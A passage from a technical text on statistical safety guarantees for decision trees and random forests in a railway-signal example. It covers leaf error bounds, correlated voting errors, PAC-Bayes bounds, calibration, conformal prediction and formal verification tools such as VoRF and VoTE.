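Another approach is to leave cases undecided near the thresholds, where a small change in a reading would change the label. *Ternary Decision Trees with Locally-Adaptive Uncertainty Zones* (2026) tested several ways of setting the width of these zones on artificial data with a known Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. Ideally, the share of undecided cases would be about equal to the Bayes error, but no method achieved this. With one method, which sets the width from the gap between the classes at each split, the share was only 0.09 to 0.42 times the Bayes error. The paper explains that the uncertainty of a single threshold differs from the overlap of the classes in the whole input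 space. Such a zone may well reduce errors, but measuring by how much requires a fresh test of the remaining green answers.

### Turning leaves red after the test

Changing a classifier in response to its test results normally invalidates the test. Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues (2023) describe a useful exception in *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers*. It applies to classifiers with a single adjustable parameter that shrinks or expands the region they classify as safe, where the smaller regions always lie inside the larger ones. The paper shows that a developer may choose this parameter using the test data and still obtain a valid bound, without correcting for the number of settings considered.

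The method has been applied to classifiers such as support vector machines, but it also suits a tree. Before the test, the developer ranks the green leaves from most to least trustworthy, for example by their share of green training points, and decides how many dangerous errors may remain. If the limit is zero, then after the test the developer relabels green leaves as red one by one, starting with the least trustworthy, until no red test point falls in a green leaf.

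Suppose the ranking puts the left strip of the five-leaf tree last. That strip contains both red test points, so it turns red, and the other two green leaves do not change. The bound falls from 0.00063 to 3/10,000, or 0.0003, but almost 7 percent of inputs now cause needless stops. If the ranking had put the left strip first, all three green leaves would have had to turn red, and no train would move.

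The method works because the regions are nested. The green region becomes too dangerous beyond some position in the ranking, and the test can mislead the developer only if it produces no red points in the region up to that position. A developer who could turn any combination of leaves red would have many more chances of being misled.

Leaving some errors in place makes the result less sensitive to a single odd test point but needs more data. For a bound of 0.001 at 95 percent confidence, Carlevaro and colleagues' explicit formula requires about 22,400 cases, of which 11 may remain as dangerous errors.

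The formula in their definition limits the probability that an input is both unsafe and in the safe region, which is the failure probability used here. The sentence that explains the formula instead describes the probability that an input is unsafe given that it lies in the region. In the example, the two remaining green leaves receive 31.5 percent of the inputs, so a bound of 0.0003 on the first probability allows the second to be as high as about 0.001.

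### A bound from the size of the tree

A developer can also bound the failure probability from the training data alone, by allowing for the number of trees that CART could have chosen. The idea is to give every possible tree a code made of bits, with no code forming the beginning of another. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) calls such a scheme a description language and relates it to Occam's razor, because it favours trees with short descriptions. The union bound then divides the permitted error probability δ unequally, giving a tree with a code of b bits the share δ × 2⁻ᵇ. If the tree makes no dangerous errors on n training points, its failure probability is at most

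(b × ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n

with confidence 1 − δ. The training points still have to be independent draws from the operational profile.

A tree with 20 leaves has 19 splits. One simple code uses:

- 39 bits for the shape, one for each split or leaf;
- 19 bits to say whether each split uses x₁ or x₂;
- 190 bits for the thresholds, if each is a multiple of 1/1,024;
- 20 bits for the labels.

That makes 268 bits. With 10,000 error-free training points and 95 percent confidence, the bound is (185.8 + 3.0)/10,000, or 0.019. The table compares it with the other bounds for the same tree. The last row uses the square-root form, which also allows training errors.

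| Bound for a 20-leaf tree | 10,000 error-free points used for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One overall test bound | testing | 0.0003 |
| Separate leaf bounds with Bonferroni, added up | testing | 0.012 |
| Size bound for error-free training | training | 0.019 |
| Size bound, square-root form | training | 0.097 |

The size bound is 63 times looser than the overall test bound. The developer would need about 630,000 error-free training points to bring it down to 0.0003. The bound is tighter for small trees. The original three-leaf tree takes 30 bits under the same code, which gives a bound of 0.0024.

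*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a set of lecture notes, gives a version of the bound based on depth, the largest number of questions between the top of the tree and a leaf. A full tree of depth d has 2ᵈ leaves, and there are 2 to the power 2ᵈ ways to label them with two classes. The logarithm of that number dominates the bound, so each additional level roughly doubles the data required. This count covers only the labels, so if CART also chooses the inputs and thresholds, as in the red and green problem, the bound must include those choices too.

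Unlike a test, the size bound holds for all trees at once, so a developer can prune a tree, compare versions and keep the best without invalidating the bound. *Generalization Properties of Decision Trees on Real-valued and Categorical Features* (2022) bases a pruning algorithm on this property. The paper bounds the number of ways a tree of a given shape can divide the training points, so it does not have to round the thresholds. The algorithm removes splits as long as this lowers the bound on the error, and it needs no validation data. With the simple code above, each leaf removed saves 14 bits and lowers the bound by about 0.001, provided the smaller tree still makes no dangerous errors in training. The developer can therefore use the size bound to choose a tree and save the remaining data for the final test.

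### Published models that rely on leaves

In one family of published safety models, a decision tree estimates how often another classifier is wrong. Researchers at the Fraunhofer institute IESE call this an uncertainty wrapper, and *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes how it works. The wrapper treats the classifier, often a neural network, as a black box. The tree learns to use facts such as rain or a dirty lens to separate situations in which the classifier is often wrong from those in which it is usually right. The developers then count the classifier's errors in each leaf on new, representative data and calculate an upper bound on its error rate at a chosen confidence level. In operation, the system looks up the leaf for the current situation and reports the bound with the classifier's answer. A second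 component estimates how likely it is that the system is being used outside its intended conditions.

This is the leaf-by-leaf calculation from the start of this section, with "the classifier is wrong" in place of "the point is really red". The leaf sizes in published applications show how strong the resulting guarantees can be:

- *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) wraps a network that reads traffic signs. It prunes the tree until each leaf has at least 200 calibration points and uses a confidence level of 99.9 percent. Even an error-free leaf of the minimum size then has a bound of 3.4 percent.
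- *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) wraps a model that identifies blood cells, at a confidence level of 99 percent. The minimum is 200 points per leaf for lymphocytes and 50 for other cell types, so the best possible bounds for leaves of those sizes are 2.3 and 8.8 percent.

Such figures are good enough to tell a doctor or a driver when to be careful, but they are far from meeting a safety target. A single leaf would need about 4,600 images, all classified correctly, to meet the limit of 0.002 that Kläs and colleagues set for their stop-sign detector, at their confidence level of 99.99 percent.

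In *Adaptive Uncertainty Quantification for Generative AI*, Kim, O'Hagan and Ročková (2024) use a similar wrapper for models whose training data the user cannot see. They fit a tree to scores that measure how poorly the model's predictions match known answers, then calibrate each group of inputs separately.

The error bound can change abruptly at the boundary between two leaves. A pedestrian detector might receive one bound at 14.9 metres and a very different one at 15.1 metres. Gerber and colleagues point out that the bounds are still statistically valid, but that these jumps are unintuitive and make the estimate sensitive to noise. They tried five replacements on simulated street scenes, including random forests and trees that send an input down both branches with different weights. All five smoothed the estimates, and random forests looked most promising on the Brier score, which measures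 how far predicted probabilities are from what happened. All five were also harder to interpret than a single tree and took longer to run. A smoothed estimate averages over several leaves instead of counting errors in one group of inputs, so the guarantee for a single leaf does not automatically apply to it.

*Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions* (2022) models trees that do the classifying themselves. It takes a single input, assumes a probability distribution for the noise in its readings, and calculates the probability that the noisy input still lands in a box with the same label. The calculation is easy because the boxes are rectangular. If the noise is independent across readings, the probability of landing in a box is the product of one probability per reading, and the method adds these products over all boxes with that label.

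For example, suppose that a red signal would give a reading of x₁ = 0.42 and x₂ = 0.60 without noise, and that the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.02. The tree classifies the signal as green if the noise pushes x₁ above 0.45, which is 1.5 standard deviations away. The probability of this is 6.7 percent. With a camera that halves the noise, the distance is three standard deviations and the probability is 0.13 percent.

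The method measures whether the label stays the same, even if it was wrong to begin with, so a red point deep inside a green leaf would count as very robust. To get a failure probability, the engineer has to know the true class of the noise-free signals and average over all the red signals the train will meet. For signals far from a threshold, the result also depends on the tail of the assumed noise, the same weakness as in the model with two normal populations.

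## Random forests: why votes do not multiply safety

A tree that labels one red signal in ten green is useless for a safety function, so it is tempting to grow 25 such trees and let them vote. The forest then labels a red signal green only if at least 13 trees do. If the trees err independently, the probability of this comes from the binomial distribution:

Σ C(25, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 13 to 25

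The sum is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, about 600 times better than SIL 4 requires on the per-demand scale. For a realistic forest, this result is wrong by a factor of more than 100,000 because the trees do not err independently.

### The same calculation with correlated errors

Hardly any tree gets the easy red signals wrong, but most trees get the hard ones wrong. The beta-binomial model describes this by drawing the share of wrong votes for each signal from a beta distribution and then letting each tree err with that probability. The more this share varies between signals, the more strongly the errors of any two trees are correlated.

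With an average error of 10 percent and a correlation of 0.2, the beta distribution has parameters 0.4 and 3.6. The probability of 13 or more wrong votes is then 2.8 percent. Even with an unlimited number of trees, it would fall only to 2.3 percent. This is the share of signals on which more than half of all the trees the algorithm could grow are wrong.

This simple model fits real forests well. Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, trained forests of 100 trees on standard data sets. They recorded how often a tree was wrong and how often two trees were wrong on the same input, which together give the correlation. The table compares the error the model predicts for a very large forest with the error they measured on five two-class data sets.

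| Data set | Average tree error | Correlation of errors | Predicted forest error | Measured forest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice (DNA) | 17.6% | 0.12 | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| COD-RNA | 8.5% | 0.33 | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| Phishing websites | 5.1% | 0.40 | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| w1a | 1.9% | 0.53 | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Adult (incomes) | 20.9% | 0.47 | 17% | 17% |

With independent errors, each of these forests would be wrong less than once in a billion inputs.

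### Why trees fail together

All the trees learn from the same data. Suppose that in part of the square the border between red and green lies at x₁ = 0.45, and that the nearest training points are red at 0.36, 0.37 and 0.38 and green at 0.46, 0.47 and 0.48. CART puts its threshold midway between the highest red and the lowest green point, at 0.42. A bootstrap sample can leave out some of these points, which moves the threshold slightly, but it cannot add a point in the gap. A tree labels a red signal at 0.44 correctly only if its sample lacks all three green points, which happens about one time in 20, so about 19 trees in 20 label the signal green.

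Wrong labels have a similar effect. A mislabelled training point is in about 63 percent of the bootstrap samples, and a tree grown to full size reproduces the label of every point in its sample, so most of the trees are usually wrong at that point. The vote removes the error only further away, where the trees' boxes around that point no longer overlap. Resampling does not remove errors caused by overlap between the classes themselves.

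In redundant hardware, engineers call this problem common-cause failure. Suppose each of two relays fails with a probability of 0.001. If they failed independently, both would fail together once in a million demands. If 5 percent of failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a power surge, the probability is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, or 50 times higher. The overlap is larger in the example forest, where any second tree shares 28 percent of the first tree's errors. Hardware engineers can separate the cables or buy from two manufacturers, but the trees of a forest share their training data by design. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee showed that even programs written by separate teams should be expected to fail together more often than if their failures were independent, because some inputs are harder than others for every team.

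Voting can work very well when errors do not overlap. If each of three trees is wrong on a different third of the inputs, the forest is never wrong. But voting can also make the forest's error higher than the average tree error. If two of three trees err on 15 percent of the inputs and none err elsewhere, the average tree error is 10 percent and the forest's error is 15 percent.

### Breiman's bound

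Breiman's 2001 paper on random forests gives a bound that takes correlation into account:

forest error ≤ ρ(1 − s²)/s²

The strength s is the average margin over all inputs, where the margin for one input is the share of trees that vote for the right label minus the share that vote for the wrong one. With two classes, s equals 1 minus twice the average tree error. The other quantity, ρ, is the average correlation between the errors of two trees. If an engineer measures s and ρ on red signals only, the bound applies to dangerous failures per red signal.

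The proof has three steps:

- The forest errs only if the margin is zero or negative, which means at least s below its average.
- By Chebyshev's inequality, a quantity with variance V falls that far from its average with probability at most V/s².
- One tree scores +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so its score has variance 1 − s². Averaging over many trees removes the independent part of this variance and leaves at most ρ(1 − s²).

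For the example forest, s is 0.8 and ρ is 0.2, so the bound is 0.2 × 0.36/0.64, or 11 percent. To reduce the bound to 10⁻³ with the same trees, the correlation would have to be below 0.0018, but the lowest value in the table above is 0.12. If the correlation stayed at 0.2, the average tree error would have to fall to 0.12 percent, and then a single tree would almost meet the target.

Better estimates of s and ρ would not help. The one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality lowers the bound to 10.1 percent, and no bound based only on these two numbers can be lower. The reason is that a forest whose votes split evenly on 10.1 percent of the signals, with 5.5 percent wrong votes on all the others, has the same strength and correlation. If a tie counts as an error, that forest fails on 10.1 percent of signals. The beta model reaches 2.3 percent by also assuming a shape for the distribution,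 and in the far tail that assumption is as hard to check as the assumption of normality was for a single threshold.

### Newer bounds for majority votes

Later research has produced several related bounds. The first-order bound is twice the average tree error, because at least half the trees are wrong whenever the forest is. The second-order bound, from Masegosa and colleagues, is four times the joint error, which is the probability that two randomly chosen trees are both wrong. It holds because the square of the share of wrong votes is at least a quarter whenever the forest is wrong. The C-bound is the one-sided Chebyshev bound from the previous paragraph. For the example forest, the three bounds are 20, 11.2 and 10.1 percent.

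According to *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026), the C-bound is lowest when two trees disagree more often than a tree errs, and the first-order bound is lowest otherwise. In the example forest, two trees disagree on 14.4 percent of signals and a tree errs on 10 percent, so the C-bound is lowest.

These formulas need the true error rates. PAC-Bayes theory supplies bounds on them from data. Its name combines "probably approximately correct" learning with the Bayesian idea of a prior, which here is a set of voting weights chosen before anyone sees the data. For n points and a permitted error probability δ, the observed average error ê and the true one e satisfy

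kl(ê‖e) ≤ (K + ln(2√n/δ))/n

where kl(ê‖e) = ê ln(ê/e) + (1 − ê) ln((1 − ê)/(1 − e)) measures the gap between them. K is a penalty for weights that depart from the prior, and it is zero if every tree has an equal vote from the start.

The developer needs no extra test data, because they can test each tree on the training points that its bootstrap sample left out. With 10,000 training points, each tree has about 3,700 of these. If no tree made an error on them, the average tree error would be at most 0.0021 with 95 percent confidence, and the forest's error at most 0.0042. Testing the forest directly on 10,000 fresh points without an error would bound its error at 0.0003 with the same confidence.

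Masegosa and colleagues calculated all three kinds of bound at 95 percent confidence. The table shows a selection, in percent.

| Data set | Forest's test error | First-order | Second-order | Best C-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 0.015 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 0.80 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Sensorless | 0.13 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Pendigits | 0.85 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 21.3 |
| COD-RNA | 4.0 | 18.7 | 17.2 | 18.1 |
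| Adult | 16.9 | 45.2 | 57.9 | 57.2 |

The lowest bound in the study, 0.38 percent for Shuttle, is almost four times the target of 10⁻³ and 25 times the forest's actual error rate. The forest made about two errors on average on the 11,600 Shuttle records held back for testing. For two errors, the Clopper-Pearson bound is 0.054 percent, so the ordinary test would have met the target.

Lorenzen, Igel and Seldin (2018) made this comparison on 14 data sets in *On PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Random Forests*. A bound from a separate validation set was the tightest every time. On the Adult data it was 16.9 percent, compared with 42.6 percent for the best of the others. But setting aside validation data left less for training, which usually made the forest less accurate. On a data set of tic-tac-toe positions, the test error rose from 8.8 to 14.2 percent, even though the best available bound fell from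 62.7 to 22.1 percent.

Little data is available for computing the second-order and C-bounds, because only about 13 percent of the training points are missing from the samples of both trees in a pair. Masegosa and colleagues drew bootstrap samples of half the usual size, which raises this share to about 37 percent. On the Splice dataset, the second-order bound fell from 43.7 to 35.8 percent, while the forest's error rose only from 3.0 to 3.4 percent. Unlabelled data can also help. With two classes, the joint error equals the average tree error minus half the rate of disagreement, and disagreement can be measured without labels. But as a rule of thumb, this helps only when the number of unlabelled points exceeds the square of the number of labelled points, so 3,000 labelled signals would require more than nine million unlabelled ones.

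### Results from 2025 and 2026

Leblanc and Germain (2025) improve on the factor of two in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*. That factor covers the case where barely half the votes are wrong, which often cannot happen. With three equally weighted trees, a wrong majority has at least two thirds of the votes, so the factor is only 1.5. With 25 equally weighted trees, it is 25/13, or about 1.92. Leblanc and Germain find the smallest possible wrong majority for any set of weights, then adjust the weights so that the votes cannot split almost evenly.

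On Sensorless, this method gave a forest of 200 trees a bound of 1.4 percent and a test error of 0.4 percent, while the first-order, second-order and binomial methods all had bounds above 15 percent. On MNIST's handwritten digits, it also had the lowest bound, 23.6 percent, but the forest's test error was 22.6 percent. The second-order method had a bound of 44.7 percent for a forest with a test error of 4.4 percent. A developer who picked the lowest bound would have chosen a forest with five times as many errors. Masegosa and colleagues saw the same effect in 2020. When they chose the weights to minimise the first-order bound, almost all the weight went to a few trees, and the error on MNIST rose from 3.1 to 16 percent. When they minimised the second-order bound instead, the error was 3.2 percent.

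Bastian and colleagues bound the error of the vote directly. Their algorithm learns a probability distribution over sets of weights, draws one set at random and keeps it fixed. With high probability, the bound holds for the vote with those weights. On their two-class data sets, where the voters were single-split trees with thresholds set in advance, the lowest bound for such a vote was 5.95 percent, compared with 12.3 percent for the first-order method on the same data.

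The trees in a full forest depend on the data, so the method trains two forests on separate halves of the data and tests each on the other half. The guarantee covers only the average error of the two forests. If a railway installed just one of them, that forest's error could be as high as twice the bound.

These papers improve the theory considerably, but none of their bounds comes near 10⁻³, so they are more useful for designing a forest than for certifying one.

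### Out-of-bag error

Random forests provide an error estimate from their own training data. For each training point, only the trees whose bootstrap samples left that point out vote. The out-of-bag error is the share of points that these votes get wrong. Lorenzen and colleagues note that it has estimated the error on new data well in experiments.

The out-of-bag error estimate can be too high because only about 37 percent of the trees vote on each point, or about nine in a forest of 25. In the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.2, a forest of nine trees misclassifies 3.8 percent of red signals, while a forest of 25 misclassifies 2.8 percent. With several hundred trees, this bias almost disappears.

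For safety, an out-of-bag error that is too low is a greater worry than one that is too high. Suppose the training data contain ten video frames of every signal. When a tree's sample leaves out one frame, it almost certainly contains at least one of the other nine, so the tree has learned from that signal. The out-of-bag error then measures how well the forest recognises signals it has already seen. Drawing whole signals instead of frames for the bootstrap samples fixes this. The estimate also becomes too low if a developer tries many settings and keeps the one with the lowest out-of-bag error.

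Even without these biases, a developer cannot put the out-of-bag errors into the Clopper-Pearson formula. The formula requires one fixed classifier and independent test points, but a different group of trees classifies each out-of-bag point, and none of these groups is the forest that goes into service. The errors also depend on one another, because every point helps to train the trees that classify the others. For example, two isolated red points may be each other's only red neighbours, so that trees trained on neither misclassify both. Nobody knows the real pattern in advance, but if errors always came in such pairs, 3,000 points would carry only as much information as 1,500, and an error-free result would support a bound of 0.002 instead of 0.001.

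The bounds of Lorenzen and colleagues are still valid because they start from individual trees. Each tree is a fixed classifier once it has been grown, and the points left out of its sample are fresh data. The out-of-bag vote is not a fixed classifier tested on fresh data, so it is best used for choosing between forests before a final test.

### Requiring more than a majority

The developer can require more than a simple majority of 13 of the 25 trees to label a signal green. The threshold can be 20 green votes, or all 25, with the forest answering red otherwise. The table shows the effect in the beta-binomial model when each tree errs on 10 percent of red signals and 10 percent of green ones, with a correlation of 0.2 between the trees' errors in both cases.

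| Green votes required | Red signals labelled green | Green signals labelled red |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 17 | 0.77% | 8.0% |
| 20 | 0.20% | 16% |
| 22 | 0.06% | 26% |
| 25 | 0.002% | 58% |

This forest needs a threshold of 22 votes to get below one dangerous failure in 1,000 red signals, and at that threshold it would stop a quarter of the trains that had a green signal. The last rows depend heavily on the shape of the beta distribution, so a developer has to measure the real figures.

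Those measurements need data that the forest was not trained on. A fully grown tree reproduces the labels in its own sample, so it can vote green on a red training point only if its sample left that point out. About nine trees in 25 meet this condition, however hard the point is to classify. A threshold of 13 would therefore look far safer on training data than it is.

The developer can, however, use the same fresh set to choose the threshold and to prove the bound. Raising the threshold can only shrink the green region, so the method of Carlevaro and colleagues for nested regions applies. The developer runs the forest on 3,000 fresh red signals and notes how many green votes each gets. If the highest number is 21, the developer sets the threshold to 22. With 95 percent confidence, the probability of a new red signal getting 22 or more green votes is then below 0.001.

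Because a single odd red signal can push the threshold very high, the developer can decide beforehand to ignore the red signal with the most green votes. That signal then counts as one permitted error, so the test needs 4,740 red signals. If too many red signals get all 25 green votes, no threshold works and the developer needs a better forest.

### Why a vote share is not a probability

When 20 of 25 trees vote green, it is natural to read this as an 80 percent chance that the signal is green. In the model behind the table, a red signal gets exactly 20 green votes with a probability of 0.00088, and a green signal does with a probability of 0.041. The chance that a signal with 20 green votes is really red then depends on how common red signals are:

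- if one signal in ten is red, it is 0.2 percent;
- if half the signals are red, it is 2.1 percent;
- if nine in ten are red, it is 16 percent.

None of these is the 20 percent that the vote share suggests. The vote share describes how the trees voted, and the trees have no information about the mix of signals on a particular line.

Calibration replaces the vote share with an observed frequency. The developer groups fresh signals by their number of green votes and counts the red ones in each group. If 21 of 1,000 signals with 20 green votes are red, the program reports a 2.1 percent chance of red whenever 20 trees vote green. Isotonic regression, a common refinement, combines neighbouring groups where necessary so that the reported chance of red never rises as green votes increase.

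For a safety claim, the developer should use an upper bound for each group instead of the raw frequency. With 21 red signals in 1,000, the Clopper-Pearson bound is 3.0 percent. The developer can then add up the groups' risks as for the leaves of a single tree. As with leaves, the figures are averages that hold only for the mix of signals in the calibration data.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

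Conformal prediction uses fresh data to turn a classifier's answer into a set of possible labels, which may contain more than one class, as Carlevaro and colleagues note. For a signal, the set can be "red", "green", "red or green", or occasionally empty. The railway would let the train proceed only if the set contains "green" alone.

In the usual version, the developer scores each of n calibration signals by the share of trees that voted against its true label. The developer then sorts the scores in ascending order and, for a permitted miss rate α, takes the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff. For a new signal, the program puts every label that scores no higher than the cutoff into a prediction set. If the new signal and the calibration signals are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to arrive in any order, the set contains the true label with a probability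 of at least 1 − α. This property, called coverage, requires no assumption about the forest or the shape of the distribution.

With α = 0.001, coverage limits the probability that the next signal is red and the forest answers "green" alone to at most 0.001, because that answer leaves out the true label. But all the misses may fall on red signals. If one signal in ten is red, the forest could fail on 1 percent of red signals and still have the guaranteed coverage. The share of "green" alone answers that are wrong can also exceed 0.001. If the forest gives that answer for only 5 percent of signals, up to 2 percent of those answers could be wrong.

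A developer can get a guarantee for red signals by calibrating on them separately. Suppose there are 999 red calibration signals, and the program rules out red only when a new signal gets more green votes than any of them. If the new signal is also red and the 1,000 signals arrive in random order, the probability that the last one has more green votes than all the others is at most 1/1,000. The program therefore wrongly rules out red for a new red signal with a probability of at most 1/1,000.

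This is almost the same procedure as the vote threshold with 3,000 signals, but the guarantee is weaker. The figure of one in 1,000 is an average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. For the set actually drawn, the chance that the failure probability exceeds 0.001 can be as much as 37 percent. Using 3,000 signals reduces this chance to 5 percent. The version with a stated confidence level is more suitable because a certifier assesses one particular system.

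Neither version rules out a signal that the forest always misclassifies, and neither is guaranteed to hold if the signals in service differ from those used for calibration.

### Noise or lack of data

A vote may be even because red and green signals produce the same readings, so that no classifier could tell them apart, or because there is too little training data near those readings. More data would help only in the second case. The first case is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise, and the second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests*, show how to separate the two.

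One of their methods uses the share of red training points in the leaf that the signal reaches in each tree. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a two-class prediction is 0 if the probability p of one class is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at an even split. The entropy of the trees' average prediction is the total uncertainty. The average of the trees' own entropies is the part due to noise. Subtracting it from the total gives the part due to disagreement between the trees, which stands for lack of data.

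| Red shares in four trees | Total | Noise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The average is 0.5 in all three rows, so a program that used only the average could not distinguish them. In the first row, the developer needs a better sensor or has to accept a red answer. In the last row, collecting more examples may solve the problem.

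The method does not work with fully grown trees, which are standard in random forests. Each leaf of such a tree contains training points from only one class, so every class share is 0 or 1, and the calculation attributes all uncertainty to lack of data even where the classes overlap. The developer has to require a minimum number of training points per leaf or smooth the shares.

Disagreement among the trees also reveals only the gaps that resampling exposes. In the example with no training points between 0.38 and 0.46, about 95 percent of the trees wrongly label the red signal at 0.44 as green, so the vote gives little sign of the gap.

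## Checking whole regions of the input space

Testing a classifier at one point doesn't show what it does at nearby points. For trees and forests, a program can check the input space one box at a time, which covers inputs that no test has tried.

### The boxes of a forest

A single tree's boxes are its leaves. In a forest, every input lands in one leaf of each tree, so each of the forest's boxes is an area shared by one leaf from every tree.

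The original three-leaf tree has thresholds of 0.40 for x₁ and 0.70 for x₂. A second tree of the same shape has thresholds of 0.46 and 0.66. Picking one leaf from each tree gives nine combinations. Three are impossible, because no point has x₁ both below 0.40 and above 0.46, or x₂ both above 0.70 and below 0.66. The other six are rectangles that together fill the square. The trees agree in four of them and disagree in two narrow strips along the decision boundary.

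In 2018 Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani presented a tool called VoRF (Verifier of Random Forests) that lists these boxes, which they call equivalence classes, and checks each one against a requirement. A requirement might be that every reading with x₁ below 0.38 gets the answer red. The tool works as follows:

1. It starts with the whole input space and no votes.
2. It follows the first tree down to a leaf, shrinks the box to that leaf and records the leaf's vote.
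3. It carries the box to the next tree and does the same. If a split leaves one side of the box empty, it drops that side and every combination that would have followed.
4. After the last tree, it averages the votes and compares the result with the requirement.
5. If the requirement holds, it goes back to the next unexplored combination. If not, it stops and reports the box as a counterexample.

Step 3 makes the search feasible. With 25 trees of three leaves each, ruling out one impossible pair of leaves in the first two trees removes 3²³, or about 94 billion, combinations at once.

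The tool also has to round numbers exactly as the installed software does. Otherwise a reading very close to a threshold could fall on different sides in the two programs, and the proof would cover a slightly different forest.

The successor tool, VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles), explores the smaller side of each split first, so that it finds empty boxes sooner. It also handles gradient boosting machines, which add up the outputs of trees that are each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2021) describes a version that often stops early. For each box, it calculates a range that is certain to contain the forest's output. If that range is enough to decide whether the requirement holds, the search of that box ends. Otherwise, it continues with the next tree. For example, if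 13 of 25 trees output red throughout a box, the other 12 cannot change the majority.

### Sizes and times

The first case study used forests that predict whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide, based on six inputs such as distance and speed. The inputs were scaled to a range of one or two units. For each of 3,000 test cases, the tool checked whether the forest gave the right answer everywhere in a box extending 0.05 in every direction from the test case. The table gives the results for 25 trees.

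| Maximum depth | Accuracy | Cases right throughout the box | Time with VoTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0% | 50.3% | 5 minutes |
| 15 | 92.9% | 35.1% | 28 minutes |
| 20 | 94.5% | 29.6% | 42 minutes |

Deeper trees were more accurate but less stable, and an ordinary test would not have measured the loss of stability. VoRF took an hour and a half to verify the largest forest, which had 25 trees of depth 20. Its developers gave that size as the practical limit for data with few inputs. Verification time also depends on how the forest was trained. After Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani added noisy copies of the training cases, the share of stable cases at depth 20 rose only to 32.7 percent, while the verification time rose to almost 15 hours.

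The second case study, on images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, showed how a large number of inputs limits the check. Listing every box was possible for up to four trees of depth 10. With five, the run was stopped unfinished after 72 hours. Restricting the check to tiny brightness changes within a window of 5 × 5 pixels made it possible to check 25 trees, which took 26 minutes at depth 20. In one image, slightly changing a single pixel made a forest misclassify the digit.

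The 2021 version checked larger models on the same kind of images, with a limit of 60 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 84 images for a random forest of 75 trees of depth 5, and on 68 for a boosted model of 150 trees of depth 10. It was 1.2 times faster than Silva, a rival tool, on the slowest task and used 755 times less memory.

It also checked boosted models of 200 trees that gave steering advice in a prototype system for avoiding aircraft collisions. The system had ten published requirements, including rules on which changes of advice are allowed when the aircraft are far apart in height. Although the developers had replaced every training example that broke a requirement, the trained models failed 7 of 175 checks. A model can therefore break a requirement between training points even when every training example meets it.

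### Why the number of inputs matters so much

A single tree is easy to check because the time needed grows only in proportion to the tree's size, as *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows. The check computes the distance from a given input to the region of every leaf with a different label and takes the smallest. In the original three-leaf tree, a red signal at (0.30, 0.60) is 0.10 away from the green rectangle, so changing its readings by less than 0.10 cannot turn the answer green.

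For forests, deciding whether a small change to the input can alter the answer is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the model's size. But Chen and colleagues also show that such a method exists when the number of inputs is small and fixed. For K trees with up to n leaves each and d inputs, the time grows at most like (2Kn)ᵈ.

The number of regions to check can grow quickly with the number of inputs, even if the forest stays the same size. A forest of 25 trees with 20 leaves each has 475 splits. With two inputs, the split thresholds divide the input space into at most about 57,000 rectangles, which a computer can check almost instantly. With six inputs, there can be about 265 billion boxes, and if every split used a different input, there could be 2⁴⁷⁵.

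When exact checking takes too long, a program can calculate a guaranteed but cautious answer instead. Chen and colleagues merge the trees in small groups and calculate a distance within which the label certainly stays the same, though the true distance may be larger. For a boosted model of 200 trees on the digit images, this took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for an exact method.

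More recent results show the same limits. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports verification times between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, which grew exponentially with model size. Random forests took about ten times as long to verify as boosted trees.

Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, address the harder problem of counting all the regions in which a small change to one chosen input can shift the output by more than a set amount. Their program estimates the number to within 10 percent, with 90 percent confidence. On models of 10 to 100 trees with depths of 3 to 6, it solved 1,552 of 3,194 cases within half an hour each, while the best general-purpose counter solved 721. They suggest that a regulator could limit such regions to 1 percent of the input space. This would not limit the probability of failure, because the count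 gives every region equal weight, and one region in a hundred could receive half of all inputs.

### What a proof leaves open

A successful check proves that a stated property holds for every input in a region. It cannot show that the label is right unless somebody has specified the right label for that region. The requirements did this in the aircraft example, though Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani call them only sanity checks, not a complete safety argument. For red and green points, the engineer usually has only labelled examples.

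Checking stability cannot replace a specification, because a stable answer can be wrong. The point (0.43, 0.40) is truly red, but the original three-leaf tree classifies it as green, and a check would prove that the answer stays green for all changes of less than 0.03. A useful classifier also cannot be stable everywhere, since its answer has to change at the border between the classes.

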